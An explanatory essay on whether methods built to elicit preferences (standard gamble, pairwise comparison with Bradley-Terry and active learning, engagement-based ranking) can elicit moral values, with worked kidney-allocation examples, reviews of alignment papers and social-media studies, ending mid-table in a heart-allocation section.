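# Eliciting values with methods made for preferences: what transfers and what does not

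## What separates a value from a preference

Preference elicitation means asking people questions, or observing their choices, to estimate what they prefer. Market researchers use it to predict sales, and streaming services use it to choose what to recommend next. More recently, researchers have asked people the same kinds of question about moral matters, such as who should get a donated organ or how an AI system ought to behave. This is value elicitation, which aims to find out which standards someone holds and how they apply and weigh them. How well methods made for preferences work for values depends on how much the two differ, and philosophers, economists and computer scientists who have written about this disagree.

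Suppose we ask Maria which film she wants to watch tonight and which of two patients should get the only kidney a hospital has available. Patient A is 35, has two small children and joined the waiting list a year ago. Patient B is 60, has no dependants and has waited five years. Maria picks a thriller and patient A.

The answers look alike because each expresses a *preference*, a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. Her answer about the kidney is also a *moral judgment*, a verdict on what somebody should do in a particular case. That judgment probably rests on a *value*, a standard she uses to judge options, actions and her own preferences as better or worse. Perhaps she thinks a scarce organ should go where it adds the most years of life.

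### Four things people call values

The word "values" covers at least four things, and a study that measures one of them hasn't thereby measured the others.

Psychologists mostly use "value" to mean a broad life priority, following Shalom Schwartz. On his account, values are desirable end states or ways of behaving that guide a person across many situations and differ in importance. They form a system in which some values tend to conflict with others, as power and achievement do with benevolence and universalism. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) adopts this account for its questionnaire. Such priorities are too abstract to show how a person would decide a particular case. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, give the example of a factory that pollutes a region and also brings it jobs.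 Concern for the community can lead one person to defend the factory and another to oppose it. A researcher who knows that Maria ranks benevolence near the top would still have almost no idea which patient she would choose, because both need the kidney.

At the other extreme, "values" sometimes means large collections of moral judgments about specific cases. These judgments are concrete and easy to gather, and a hospital that has to allocate organs can act on them. They are better treated as evidence about values than as values, because people with quite different standards can reach the same verdict.

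*Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) traces the term "strong evaluation" to a 1976 essay by the philosopher Charles Taylor, who was building on Harry Frankfurt's idea of second-order desires, or desires about which desires to have. In weak evaluation a person goes for what she feels like, while in strong evaluation she sorts the desires themselves into higher and lower, or noble and base. Taylor holds that these distinctions don't become valid merely because she wants or chooses something. Meijer gives the example of a person eating ice cream on a beach. If he wanted vanilla yesterday and wants strawberry today, he can disregard yesterday's preference, but if he stopped caring about people drowning, he couldn't dismiss that change in the same way.

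This gives a rough test for Maria's two answers. If she stopped liking thrillers tomorrow, nothing would have gone wrong, but if she stopped caring which patient lives, she would probably think something had gone wrong with her. The test doesn't sort questions neatly by topic, though. Taylor meant strong evaluation to cover what makes a life worthwhile as well as morality in the narrow sense, and Maria may well think that a fifth evening of thrillers in a row is beneath her, in which case she is judging her choice of film by a standard too.

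Decision analysts use the word more practically. In *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), Ralph Keeney treats values as what people care about in a decision and asks them to write these down as objectives before they look at the alternatives. An objective has a context, an object and a direction, as in "when allocating kidneys, more years of life gained is better." Keeney also separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means to them. Someone who says "waiting time matters" might mean that patient B's five years on the list count in themselves, as a matter of fairness, or only that long waits damage health.

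Defining a value as a standard fits Taylor's evaluations best. It also fits Keeney's objectives, if the person would stand by them, and Schwartz's priorities at a very high level of generality.

### Values go in, a preference comes out

"Preference" is just as ambiguous. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds four main uses. People may mean that they enjoy one thing more than another, or that they judge it better. They may also mean favouring, as when a hiring policy gives some applicants a better chance, or simply choosing, as when a waiter asks whether a diner would prefer soup or salad. A poorly worded survey can elicit any of the four. If an interviewer asks Maria which patient she "prefers", she might report whom she feels for, whom she would pick herself, or whom the rules ought to favour.

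Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, *total comparative evaluations*. A comparative evaluation is a judgment that one thing is better than another. It is partial if it uses one criterion and total if it takes into account everything the person regards as relevant. His example is Margaret Thatcher, who might object to government health care on ideological grounds and yet favour strengthening the National Health Service on political ones. To form a preference between policies, she has to resolve the conflict between these partial evaluations. A total evaluation is not necessarily a careful one, since it can rest on a whim, or the person may abandon it as soon as they examine it properly.

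In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), Erik Angner argues instead that preferences in economics are not judgments of this kind and don't need an explicit definition, although he credits Hausman with a useful model of the theory. The model is useful for moral questions because it treats values as some of the inputs that produce a preference.

Different values can therefore lead to the same choice. Suppose Maria's brother also picks patient A, but does so because of the children. The table adds a second case in which the other patient has the dependants.

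| | Maria: most years of life gained | Her brother: protect those who depend on the patient |
|---|---|---|
| A is 35 with two children; B is 60 with no dependants | A | A |
| A is 35 with no dependants; B is 60 and raising two grandchildren | A | B |

Nobody can tell the siblings apart in the first case, and a policy built on their agreement would fail one of them as soon as a case like the second came up. Hegemann and colleagues open their paper with an office version of the problem. A digital assistant refuses a student's request for a thesis extension because its user has refused such requests before. This request involves a family emergency, and the user would have granted it, but the assistant has only the user's past decisions and not the values behind them.

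Still, the table also shows a strength of preference methods that their critics tend to overlook. A second question of the same type was enough to separate the siblings. By varying the features of the options, a researcher can learn a good deal about a person's reasons without asking for them, but can't discover a consideration that the researcher never thought to vary.

### Can preferences absorb values?

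Some theorists think the distinction matters little, since values are a special kind of preference. Even standard definitions are compatible with this view. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation about matters of value and what someone should do.

The economist John Harsanyi worked out the best-known version of this view. In the 1950s he separated a person's ordinary preferences, which may give special weight to her own interests and those of people close to her, from her *ethical preferences*, which she has when she takes an impersonal view. To take that view, Maria imagines an equal chance of being either patient. Say the kidney would add 20 years to A's life and 8 to B's, and years are all she cares about. A rule that gives it to A then offers her ½ × 20 = 10 expected extra years, and a rule that gives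 it to B offers ½ × 8 = 4. She prefers the rule that favours A. This is an ordinary choice under uncertainty, of the kind economists have studied for decades, and it delivers a moral verdict. (B's five years of waiting don't appear anywhere in the sum. Maria would have to add them as something that matters to the person she might turn out to be.)

Harsanyi also argued that we should count the preferences a person would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned with care and was in a fit state of mind to choose. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, calls these preferences "ideal", in contrast with revealed preferences, which people show in their actual choices. The distinction answers some familiar complaints. Choices can rest on misinformation, and people adapt their wishes to bad circumstances. A patient who has stopped hoping for a transplant, for example, might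 now say she is content with dialysis. On the preferentist view, such cases show that someone measured the wrong preferences, not that values are a different kind of thing.

The objection is that this reply relies on an unstated standard. Someone has to decide which conditions make a preference better, and Harsanyi himself wanted to exclude preferences that spring from malice or envy, however well informed, which looks a lot like applying a value. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on designing AI and institutions together, argues more generally that eliciting preferences well already requires a theory of what is worth caring about, and that researchers should acknowledge this.

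Elizabeth Anderson makes a more fundamental objection to the preferentists. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), she argues that people value things in different ways as well as to different degrees. Respecting a patient, loving a child and using a chair are different attitudes, each with its own reasons and standards of what is appropriate. A ranking records only the order in which someone places things, so it leaves out these differences in attitude.

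*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument to artificial intelligence. It describes the dominant approach to alignment, the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values, as four claims. The first is that people behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences. The second is that rational agents, including AI systems, maximise expected utility, a measure of how good an action's possible outcomes are, weighted by their probability. The third is that a system serving one person should do what best satisfies that person's preferences, and the fourth is that a system serving many people should do what best satisfies their combined preferences. The paper rejects all four claims, but it is presented as a broad critical review and does not claim to offer a decisive argument on any one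 point.

The claim about behaviour matters most for elicitation, and they raise three objections here. First, a preference is a "thin" concept: it says that something is better without describing what makes it better. Honesty, beauty and health are "thick" concepts, because calling an act honest both describes and praises it. Second, people construct preferences from their reasons and values, so a researcher who doesn't know those reasons will struggle to predict how someone's preferences extend to new options in ways that person would endorse. Third, a person's reasons sometimes don't settle how two options compare. Someone may have to choose between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure life in a country without political freedom, and find neither better, nor the two equally good. A utility function, the formula that gives preferred options higher numbers, cannot represent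 options that are unranked in this way.

A preferentist could reply that each value is a feature of the options, and that a utility function can give each feature a weight and add them up. Years of life gained would get one weight and dependants another, much as in the siblings' table. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a lot of merit in this reply but raise two problems. First, it assumes that people can always trade one value against another, which value pluralists such as Anderson deny. Second, many values are not features that can be read off a description. To judge whether an action is helpful, for example, one has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action got them closer to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather model a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by each standard separately, combines the results where the person can combine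 them, and then decides.

Well-designed choices carry plenty of information about the reasons behind them, so the complaint that preferences lose those reasons is overstated if it means that choices carry none. The complaint has more force when it concerns whether people endorse their own preferences. Suppose Maria's answers over fifty cases show that she favours patients who share her own background. The pattern predicts her next answer and belongs in any honest estimate of her revealed preferences, but it may also appal her. Whether it does is a fact about her values, and the simplest way to find out is to show her the pattern and ask. More choices of the same sort won't settle it. A preferentist can call her reaction a second-order preference, and perhaps that's fine, but the researcher still has to ask a different kind of question to learn about it.

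*Full-Stack Alignment* argues that if a model records only preferences, deep normative disputes look like differences in taste, and the historical move from accepting slavery to rejecting it looks like an arbitrary change in what people wanted. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes values and preferences as a hierarchy and mentions one proposal with this structure, in which users adapt a model to their own preferences within limits set by a community's values. The usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a language model to fit people's ratings of its answers. It can't maintain such a hierarchy because it treats a rating that expresses a moral commitment exactly like one that expresses a preference for short sentences.

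### What alignment researchers have done with the two words

Little of this debate seems to have reached the people who train AI systems. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) scored 94 papers on value alignment against 13 questions. By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. Only 9% started from principles. Most (91%) did not name a particular group of people whose values the system should follow.

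The 82% describes one influential line of research and is probably too high for the field as a whole. The team began with four papers, each with more than 1,000 citations, and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them. They sorted these by citation count and cut them to 94, dropping those that mention value alignment only in passing. The four starting papers are about training on human preferences, and people who cite them are more likely than most to work with preferences themselves. Hegemann and colleagues similarly note that other alignment work spells out its moral criteria or maps its judgments onto an established list of human values.

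Two of the five co-authors who did the annotation scored each paper. Their average agreement is given in the text as around 85%, but the 15 rows of the paper's reliability table average about 70%. The readers agreed 75.1% of the time on whether a paper defines values, but two readers who each answered "no" to a random 79% of the papers would agree on about 67% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 at chance level to 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.22 for this question. For preferences against principles it is 0.47, with 85.5% raw agreement, so the readers were much more consistent about the 82% than about the 79%. They agreed only 51.0% of the time on whether a paper treats values as static or changing, and 52.8% on thin against thick, so the percentages reported for those two questions deserve very little weight.

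Five researchers working from written definitions could not reliably tell whether a published paper describes values thickly or thinly. Anyone who plans to sort respondents' free-text answers by the values they express should expect at least as much trouble and plan to use several coders.

The broad finding is better supported than the exact numbers. A separate review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), also reports that authors use values, goals and preferences interchangeably when describing what a system should align with. There is some direct evidence that treating them as interchangeable loses information. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examines PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models in which people chose between responses and gave feedback. The analysis covers only conversations about values or controversial subjects,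 where one would expect values to drive the choice. Yet only 11.4% of the feedback explicitly gave agreement with the person's values as the reason, a figure best taken as a floor, since people don't always mention a value that moved them. Helpfulness, factual accuracy and style mattered more, and people did not cite values steadily more often as the values expressed in the two responses diverged. Even allowing for unstated values, using those choices as a record of values would mostly capture opinions about good writing and correct facts.

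### Where the difference might lie

If values are inputs to preferences, and preferences formed carefully enough can serve some of the same purposes as values, then arguing in general about which is more basic won't help researchers run a study. Three more specific differences might help, because researchers can check them.

One proposed difference is stability. Schwartz holds that an adult's basic values stay fairly constant, and Taylor's strong evaluations are by nature hard to drop, whereas a taste in films can change overnight. But Tzeng and Dignum stress that values evolve with culture and experience, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* warns that neither values nor preferences are necessarily stable or easy to elicit.

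Another difference is how much the answer depends on reflection. Maria can name a film in two seconds, but to answer the kidney question she has to settle a conflict between standards she may never have compared, and her answer could depend a lot on how long she thinks and what she hears in the meantime. This difference too may be one of degree. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people generally construct preferences through interaction rather than simply reveal them. If so, reflection would also matter for films, though less.

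The remaining candidate for what separates a value from a preference is contested moral content. If Maria and her brother want to watch different films, he can watch a comedy in the next room, and neither owes the other an argument. But they can't both have their way about who gets the kidney, patient B has a stake in the outcome, and each sibling may believe the other is wrong. People disagree about whether a moral answer can be mistaken in a way that a taste in films cannot.

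## How preference elicitation works and what it assumes

Economists, market researchers and engineers developed preference elicitation methods to find out what people want for themselves, such as which film to watch. Answering such questions doesn't require settling whether a moral answer can be mistaken. Most of the methods belong to one of three families. In the standard gamble, a person chooses between a sure outcome and a lottery. In pairwise comparison, a person chooses between two described options. Recommender systems, the software that selects which films or posts to show someone, use ratings and records of behaviour.

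### The standard gamble

Health economists use the standard gamble to measure how good or bad people think it is to live in a given state of health. To find out how Maria values ten years on dialysis, they might offer her a choice between that and a gamble, which gives her ten years of perfect health with probability *p* and a quick, painless death otherwise. She takes the gamble if *p* is 100% and dialysis if it is 0%, and somewhere in between she finds the two equally good. If that point is 70%, her utility for dialysis is 0.7.

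The number comes from expected utility theory. On this theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sets out, people rank gambles by their probability-weighted utility, or ought to. The end points of the scale are arbitrary, like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, so researchers set perfect health at 1 and death at 0. The expected utility of the gamble is then

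*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

and because Maria finds dialysis exactly as good as the gamble, dialysis must have a utility of *p* too.

This reasoning requires her preferences to meet four conditions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a person whose preferences meet them chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. First, she can rank any two gambles. Second, her rankings are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. Third, if she ranks one outcome between two others, some gamble between the better and the worse is exactly as good to her as the middle one. Fourth, her ranking of two gambles doesn't change when the same third outcome is mixed into both with the same probability. Someone who would not accept even the smallest risk of death to escape dialysis breaks the third condition, so she has no indifference point for a researcher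 to find.

Most people can't name their indifference point directly, so the interviewer has to find it through a series of choices. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, interviewers alternated between high and low probabilities with cancer patients, a procedure known as "ping-pong". In *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place*, the interviewer started with a gamble that was certain to give the best outcome, then lowered that probability until the participant preferred the sure thing. *A pilot Internet "Value of Health" Panel* worked upwards from low probabilities instead, because people had reportedly struggled with ping-pong. Its website also blocked illogical answers, such as taking the gamble at one probability and refusing it when the chance of full health went up. Blocking these answers makes the data tidier, but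 it also removes a sign that a respondent has misunderstood the task.

Robinson, Breckons and colleagues (2025), in *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures*, ran the procedure online with 302 members of the UK public. They wanted values for the seizures that people with glioma, a type of brain tumour, often have. For each health state, respondents saw a list of eleven choices in which the chance of death in the gamble fell from 100% to 0% in steps of ten percentage points. In each row, they marked whether they preferred the sure state, preferred the gamble or were indifferent.

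Asking people to risk death to avoid one bad day would be absurd, so the team used a chained version for single seizures. Respondents first valued a poor health state, the anchor, against death in the usual way. They then chose between a day with the seizure and a gamble between a day of perfect health and a day in the anchor state. If someone values the anchor at *H* and is indifferent when the probability of perfect health is *p*, the seizure has a value of *p* + (1 − *p*) × *H*. For instance, if *H* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.4, the value is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58.

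The mean value was 0.607 for a seizure in which the person stays fully aware and 0.522 for a tonic-clonic (convulsive) seizure. Descriptions of ten years with recurring seizures scored between 0.504, for one aware seizure a year, and 0.337, for at least one seizure with impaired awareness every week. The order is sensible, but the sizes are hard to believe. Taken literally, 0.504 means that the average respondent would accept nearly a 50% risk of dying within a week to avoid one aware seizure a year and the other problems included in the description. The standard deviations for the single seizures, which measure how widely the answers spread, are 0.37 to 0.38. The maximum on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.5, so either people disagreed enormously or many of them didn't follow the task. The second explanation is plausible, because Robinson and colleagues mention an earlier UK study, using a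 related method in which people give up years of life instead of accepting risk, that got usable answers from only seven people because most participants hadn't understood it.

### Choosing between two options

In pairwise comparison, a respondent reads descriptions of two options and says which she prefers, without having to deal with probabilities. Each question put to her is called a *query*. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons to find out what people want from heart allocation, partly because comparing options is easier than stating a number.

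Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues set out the usual formal version in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Each option is a list of features, such as the years of life a patient would gain and the years they have waited. The respondent prefers A to B exactly when her utility for A, written *u*(A), is greater than *u*(B). Despite the name, a utility function doesn't commit her to utilitarianism, since it can also give weight to a patient's past misbehaviour.

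Real people are less consistent than this. Asked the same close question twice, Maria may answer differently, so researchers add a *response model*, an assumed link between a person's utility function and the answers she gives, including her errors. The best known is the Bradley–Terry model. In its logistic form, the probability that she chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*(A) − *u*(B)))

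where e is about 2.718. If the utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. As A pulls ahead it climbs towards 100%, quickly at first and then more slowly.

Suppose Maria's utility function is *u* = 0.10 × years of life gained + 0.20 × years waited. Patient A would gain 20 years and has waited one. Patient B would gain 10 years (rather than the 8 in Harsanyi's sum, to keep the numbers round) and has waited five.

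*u*(A) = 0.10 × 20 + 0.20 × 1 = 2.2

*u*(B) = 0.10 × 10 + 0.20 × 5 = 2.0

The difference is 0.2, and 1 / (1 + e^−0.2) is about 0.55, so the model predicts that Maria picks A about 55% of the time. Under these weights, a year of waiting adds 0.20 and a year of life adds 0.10, so a year of waiting counts as much for her as two years of life. If B had waited six years, the patients would tie, and if B had waited fifteen, the probability that she picks A would fall to about 14%.

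The ratio of the weights gives the trade-off a person makes, and their size reflects how consistently the person applies it. People who are new to such results often take the weights themselves as a measure of how much someone cares. If both of Maria's weights are multiplied by ten, the patients score 22 and 20. A year of waiting is still worth two years of life, but the model now predicts that she picks A 88% of the time. So if Maria's brother has a weight of 0.40 on waiting where she has 0.20, he may care more about waiting than she does, or he may just answer more predictably. Comparing the ratios of their weights is necessary to tell which.

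A researcher sees only Maria's answers and must infer the weights from them. A rival estimate might put 0.05 on years of life and 0.20 on waiting. Under those weights A scores 1.2 and B scores 1.5, so the probability that she picks A is about 43%, compared with 55% under the first set of weights. If she picks A, her answer therefore slightly favors the first set. One answer is weak evidence, but these small advantages multiply over fifty or a hundred different pairs. Statistical software searches for the weights that make the whole set of answers most probable. For this model, that means running a logistic regression on the differences between the two patients in each pair.

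### Choosing the next question

A hundred comparisons is a lot to ask of anyone, and some reveal almost nothing about the weights. For example, if patient A would gain more years and has also waited longer, anyone who counts both features in a patient's favour will pick A. *Active learning* means choosing each query by how much it is expected to reveal, given the answers so far.

To see how this saves questions, suppose Maria never makes errors. The researcher already knows that her weight on years of life is 0.10, and wants to find her weight on waiting, which could be anything from 0 to 0.5. The researcher starts with the pair from the worked example, because A and B tie if the weight is exactly 0.25, the middle of the range. Maria picks A, so the weight must be below 0.25. The next pair should tie at 0.125, so the researcher compares a patient who would gain 15 years and has waited one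 with a patient who would gain 10 and has waited five. Maria picks the second patient, so her weight lies between 0.125 and 0.25. Each answer halves the range, so after ten questions it would be about 0.0005 wide.

One common form of active learning applies this idea by asking about the pair nearest the decision boundary, the line between pairs where the current estimate favours the first option and pairs where it favours the second. In the version Keswani and colleagues describe, the software fits a support vector machine, which finds the line that best separates the pairs where Maria chose the first patient from those where she chose the second. It then picks the pair closest to that line, because that is the pair her answers so far leave most in doubt.

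The other common form is Bayesian. The software keeps a probability for every candidate set of weights, instead of a single best guess, and calculates for each possible query how much the answer would narrow them down on average. This is the query's expected information gain:

expected gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if the weights were known

Uncertainty here means entropy, −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that Maria picks A. It is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. The subtraction removes the uncertainty that comes from her inconsistency, which no question can reduce.

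Suppose the weight on waiting is either 0.10 or 0.40, with equal probability. The weight on years of life is still 0.10, and Maria now makes errors with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. The table shows years gained and years waited in brackets.

| Query | Chance of first patient if weight is 0.10 | If weight is 0.40 | Average | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical patients | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
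| (20, 5) against (10, 1) | 80% | 93% | 87% | 0.03 bits |
| (20, 1) against (10, 5) | 65% | 35% | 50% | 0.06 bits |
| (40, 1) against (10, 13) | 86% | 14% | 50% | 0.41 bits |

The second query is easy and reveals little, because she would probably pick the first patient under either weight. The last query is far more informative than the rest. Each weight gives a fairly confident prediction and the two predictions conflict, so her answer is strong evidence for one of the weights. Averaged over both weights, this query is nearly a tie. Two identical patients are a perfect tie, but her choice between them would reveal nothing. A crude search for the pair nearest the boundary could still select them, while the Bayesian calculation rules them out.

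Both forms therefore choose questions whose options are nearly tied according to the software's current estimate. As the estimate improves, the options tend to be nearly tied for Maria too, and people answer such questions least consistently. An interview made up of hard questions is also tiring. For preferences, these drawbacks are usually acceptable, although Keswani and colleagues found in simulations of moral judgments that active learning can lose its advantage over random questions when people change their minds or the model is wrong.

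### Ratings and records of behaviour

A rating is the simplest thing to ask for. Streaming services have used stars and thumbs, and health researchers ask people to put a cross on a 100-millimetre line that runs from "worst imaginable health" to "perfect health". People understand the line easily, according to *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, but researchers often don't regard the scores as true utilities because the task involves no risk. Ratings also depend on how each person uses the scale. Four stars from Maria may be high praise, while her brother gives four stars to everything he finishes. A service has to correct for such habits before using one person's ratings to predict another's.

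Most people rate very few items, though, and social media platforms have an enormous number to sort. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts the output of Twitter, now X, at about 400 million posts a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. The software removes plainly illegal posts, picks a set of candidates for each user and ranks them. The platform wants to keep people entertained so that they see more advertising, but "entertain this person" is too vague a goal to decide between two posts. The software can, however, predict and count engagement, such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time.

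The software ranks the candidates by estimating from past behaviour how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, multiplying each probability by a weight and adding the results. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for at least two minutes. Predicted replies counted for up to 27 times as much as predicted likes. Suppose Maria has a 10% chance of liking one post and a 1% chance of replying to it. If only likes and replies count, its score is 0.10 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.37. She is twice as likely to like a second post but has only a 0.2% chance of replying to it, so it scores about 0.25 and appears lower down. Her reactions to the posts she sees are then used in the next predictions.

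The platform also assumes a response model, although a user who engages with a post isn't answering a question. It treats engagement as a sign that the user wants to see the post. Economists call this a revealed preference. Platforms also collect some stated preferences, through short surveys about single posts and buttons such as "Show less", but they collect far more clicks, and engagement still dominates the ranking.

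### Engaging with posts without wanting them

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues checked whether the posts that Twitter's ranking selected were the ones people said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their engagement-based timelines. As a baseline, the team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Without this baseline, an angry timeline might only show that the user follows angry accounts.

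Users then saw the tweets in random order. For each one, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. If they considered a tweet political, they also answered questions about its leaning and its hostility to the other side. The table gives the effect of engagement ranking compared with the chronological baseline, in standard deviations (SD) of the baseline answers.

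| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| User wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| User wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies, in political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 SD |

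Twitter's own experiments had already shown that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline than with the chronological one, so by that measure they prefer it. When asked, they preferred its tweets only very slightly overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. Engagement was therefore a passable guide to what people wanted overall but a poor one for political posts, where values are more likely to be involved.

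People's stated wishes have biases of their own, so it doesn't follow that platforms should just ask. Milli and colleagues took the twenty or so tweets each person had judged, scored them 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and built a new timeline from the top ten. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from showing fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Economists have long distrusted stated preferences because they can fail to predict behaviour and because respondents may say what they think the researcher wants to hear.

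The results come from a single period on one platform, with participants who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally. The new timeline could draw on only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement-based ranking had already selected.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compare the ranking directly with people's values. They recruited 715 US users of X in autumn 2024, asked about their values in Schwartz's sense, and used a language model trained on human judgments to label the values that posts expressed. Posts from accounts people followed matched their stated values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. The values that the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with people's stated values. The mismatch was much larger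 for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican figure was slightly positive.

Posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values, while posts they replied to fitted much less well and, among Democrats, ran slightly against them (−0.07). This may be because people reply in order to object, and the ranking counts the objection as a request for more. Epstein and colleagues say that this mechanism still needs a causal test, and their evidence on replies is thin. They recorded 961 usable acts of engagement from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8% of engagement. If this explanation is right, more data of the same kind won't help, because the mistake lies in how the response model interprets Maria's behaviour rather than in how the platform records it.

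### Six assumptions

All three families of methods use observable answers or actions to infer an unobservable ranking, and the inference depends on several assumptions. None of these is strictly true even for films, but a streaming service can tolerate the inaccuracy.

Preference elicitation first assumes that Maria has a utility function before anyone asks about it. If she makes up her mind while answering, the researcher is measuring something that the question helped to create. This does little harm with films. She has seen hundreds, so even an improvised answer draws on plenty of experience, and if she guesses wrongly about a genre she has never tried, she loses only an evening.

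Her preferences must also remain stable at least from when she answers until someone uses the result. Her taste in films changes, but a streaming service collects new evidence every week and can give it more weight than the old. An outdated recommendation is a small nuisance that she can ignore.

Preference elicitation also assumes that the form of the question doesn't matter, so that any sound method would recover the same ranking. Health research gives good reason to doubt this. In *Parents of healthy children assign lower quality of life measure to scenarios*, researchers described the same illnesses to two groups of parents, as "cancer" to one and as "a serious illness" to the other, and the standard gamble gave lower values for the cancer version. Robinson and colleagues got a mean of 0.318 for an anchor state that the standard UK value set puts at 0.100, but different people answered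 at different times, so the method may not be the only cause. The standard gamble is particularly vulnerable because people don't take probabilities at face value. If someone finds $10 for certain exactly as good as a 60% chance of $20, he may value the second ten dollars less than the first, or he may value them equally and treat 60% as if it were 50%. We can't tell which from his answer. With films, star ratings and side-by-side choices might rank the third and fourth titles differently, but Maria would probably enjoy either.

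The methods also assume that she can compare all the options. A *forced choice* is a query that allows no tie, refusal or third option, so she has to name a winner even if she can't rank the options, and the software records her answer like any other. If she can't decide between a documentary about glaciers and a comedy, she can toss a coin, because nobody will ask her to justify the result and she can watch the other film tomorrow.

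Preference elicitation also assumes that errors are random. If Maria sometimes taps the wrong button, her mistakes largely cancel out over many answers. Errors that lean one way don't cancel, however many answers the researcher collects. For example, she might give high ratings to solemn films that she admires but never feels like watching. A streaming service can soon detect this bias, because she switches off the three-hour historical drama it recommends after ten minutes. Few moral surveys can be corrected this way, because nothing happens after the respondent picks patient A that would show her answer was a mistake.

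Finally, preference elicitation assumes that the respondent is the authority on the answer. If Maria says she wants the thriller, nobody else can overrule her, even if she later regrets it. The assumption doesn't settle which of her responses has authority when they conflict, as the Twitter users' did, and a company may choose the one that keeps her subscribed. Her authority over the film is easy to justify because she will be watching it, but that justification doesn't extend to the kidney, which will go to someone else.

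## Choosing what to ask and how to model the answer

Since the kidney will go to someone else, it isn't obvious what to ask Maria. A researcher could ask her to choose between two patients, to say whether waiting time matters more than years of life, or to compare what two allocation systems would achieve in a year. The researcher must also decide whether Maria may decline to favour either side, whether she answers with a choice or a number, and whether to ask for her reasons.

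### Cases or outcomes

Organ allocation in the United States already uses elicited preferences. Under continuous distribution, a system now in force for lungs and under consideration for hearts, each candidate's score is a weighted sum of attributes such as urgency, expected benefit and distance from the donor. To find the weights, the US transplant network uses the analytic hierarchy process, a method from the 1970s. People compare two attributes at a time, such as blood type and distance, and say which matters more if all else is equal.

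The answer to "which is more important?" depends on how much the attributes vary. In Maria's worked example, the weights are 0.10 for a year of life gained and 0.20 for a year waited. If candidates differ by up to 20 years in life gained and up to 5 in time waited, life gained can move the score by 2.0 and waiting by only 1.0. If they differ by up to 5 years in life gained and up to 10 in time waited, the figures are 0.5 and 2.0. Maria's values are the same in both cases, but the answers are opposite, and the question doesn't specify which ranges she should assume.

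Asking people to compare two described patients avoids this problem because the descriptions state the amounts. But patients differ in so many ways that a full set of comparisons would overwhelm the people answering, as *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) points out. The paper also recommends designing the elicitation with incentives in mind. Maria gains nothing by misreporting her taste in films, but a surgeon whose patients tend to live far from donors could gain by understating the importance of distance.

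Zilberstein and colleagues give another reason not to ask people to choose between patients. They argue that people want an allocation system to produce good results over thousands of transplants, and that choosing between two patients is about how to get those results. Someone who always favours the patient with more years to gain may not know how many others would die waiting under that rule. So the researchers asked people to compare hypothetical yearly results, then used software to find a policy that would produce the ones they preferred.

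The table shows a pair from the study's interface, where respondents could choose A, B or "too close to call". The last column gives the study's average weights, which add up to 1 and apply to measures rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Result of the policy | A | B | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
| One-year survival of listed patients who get no transplant | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
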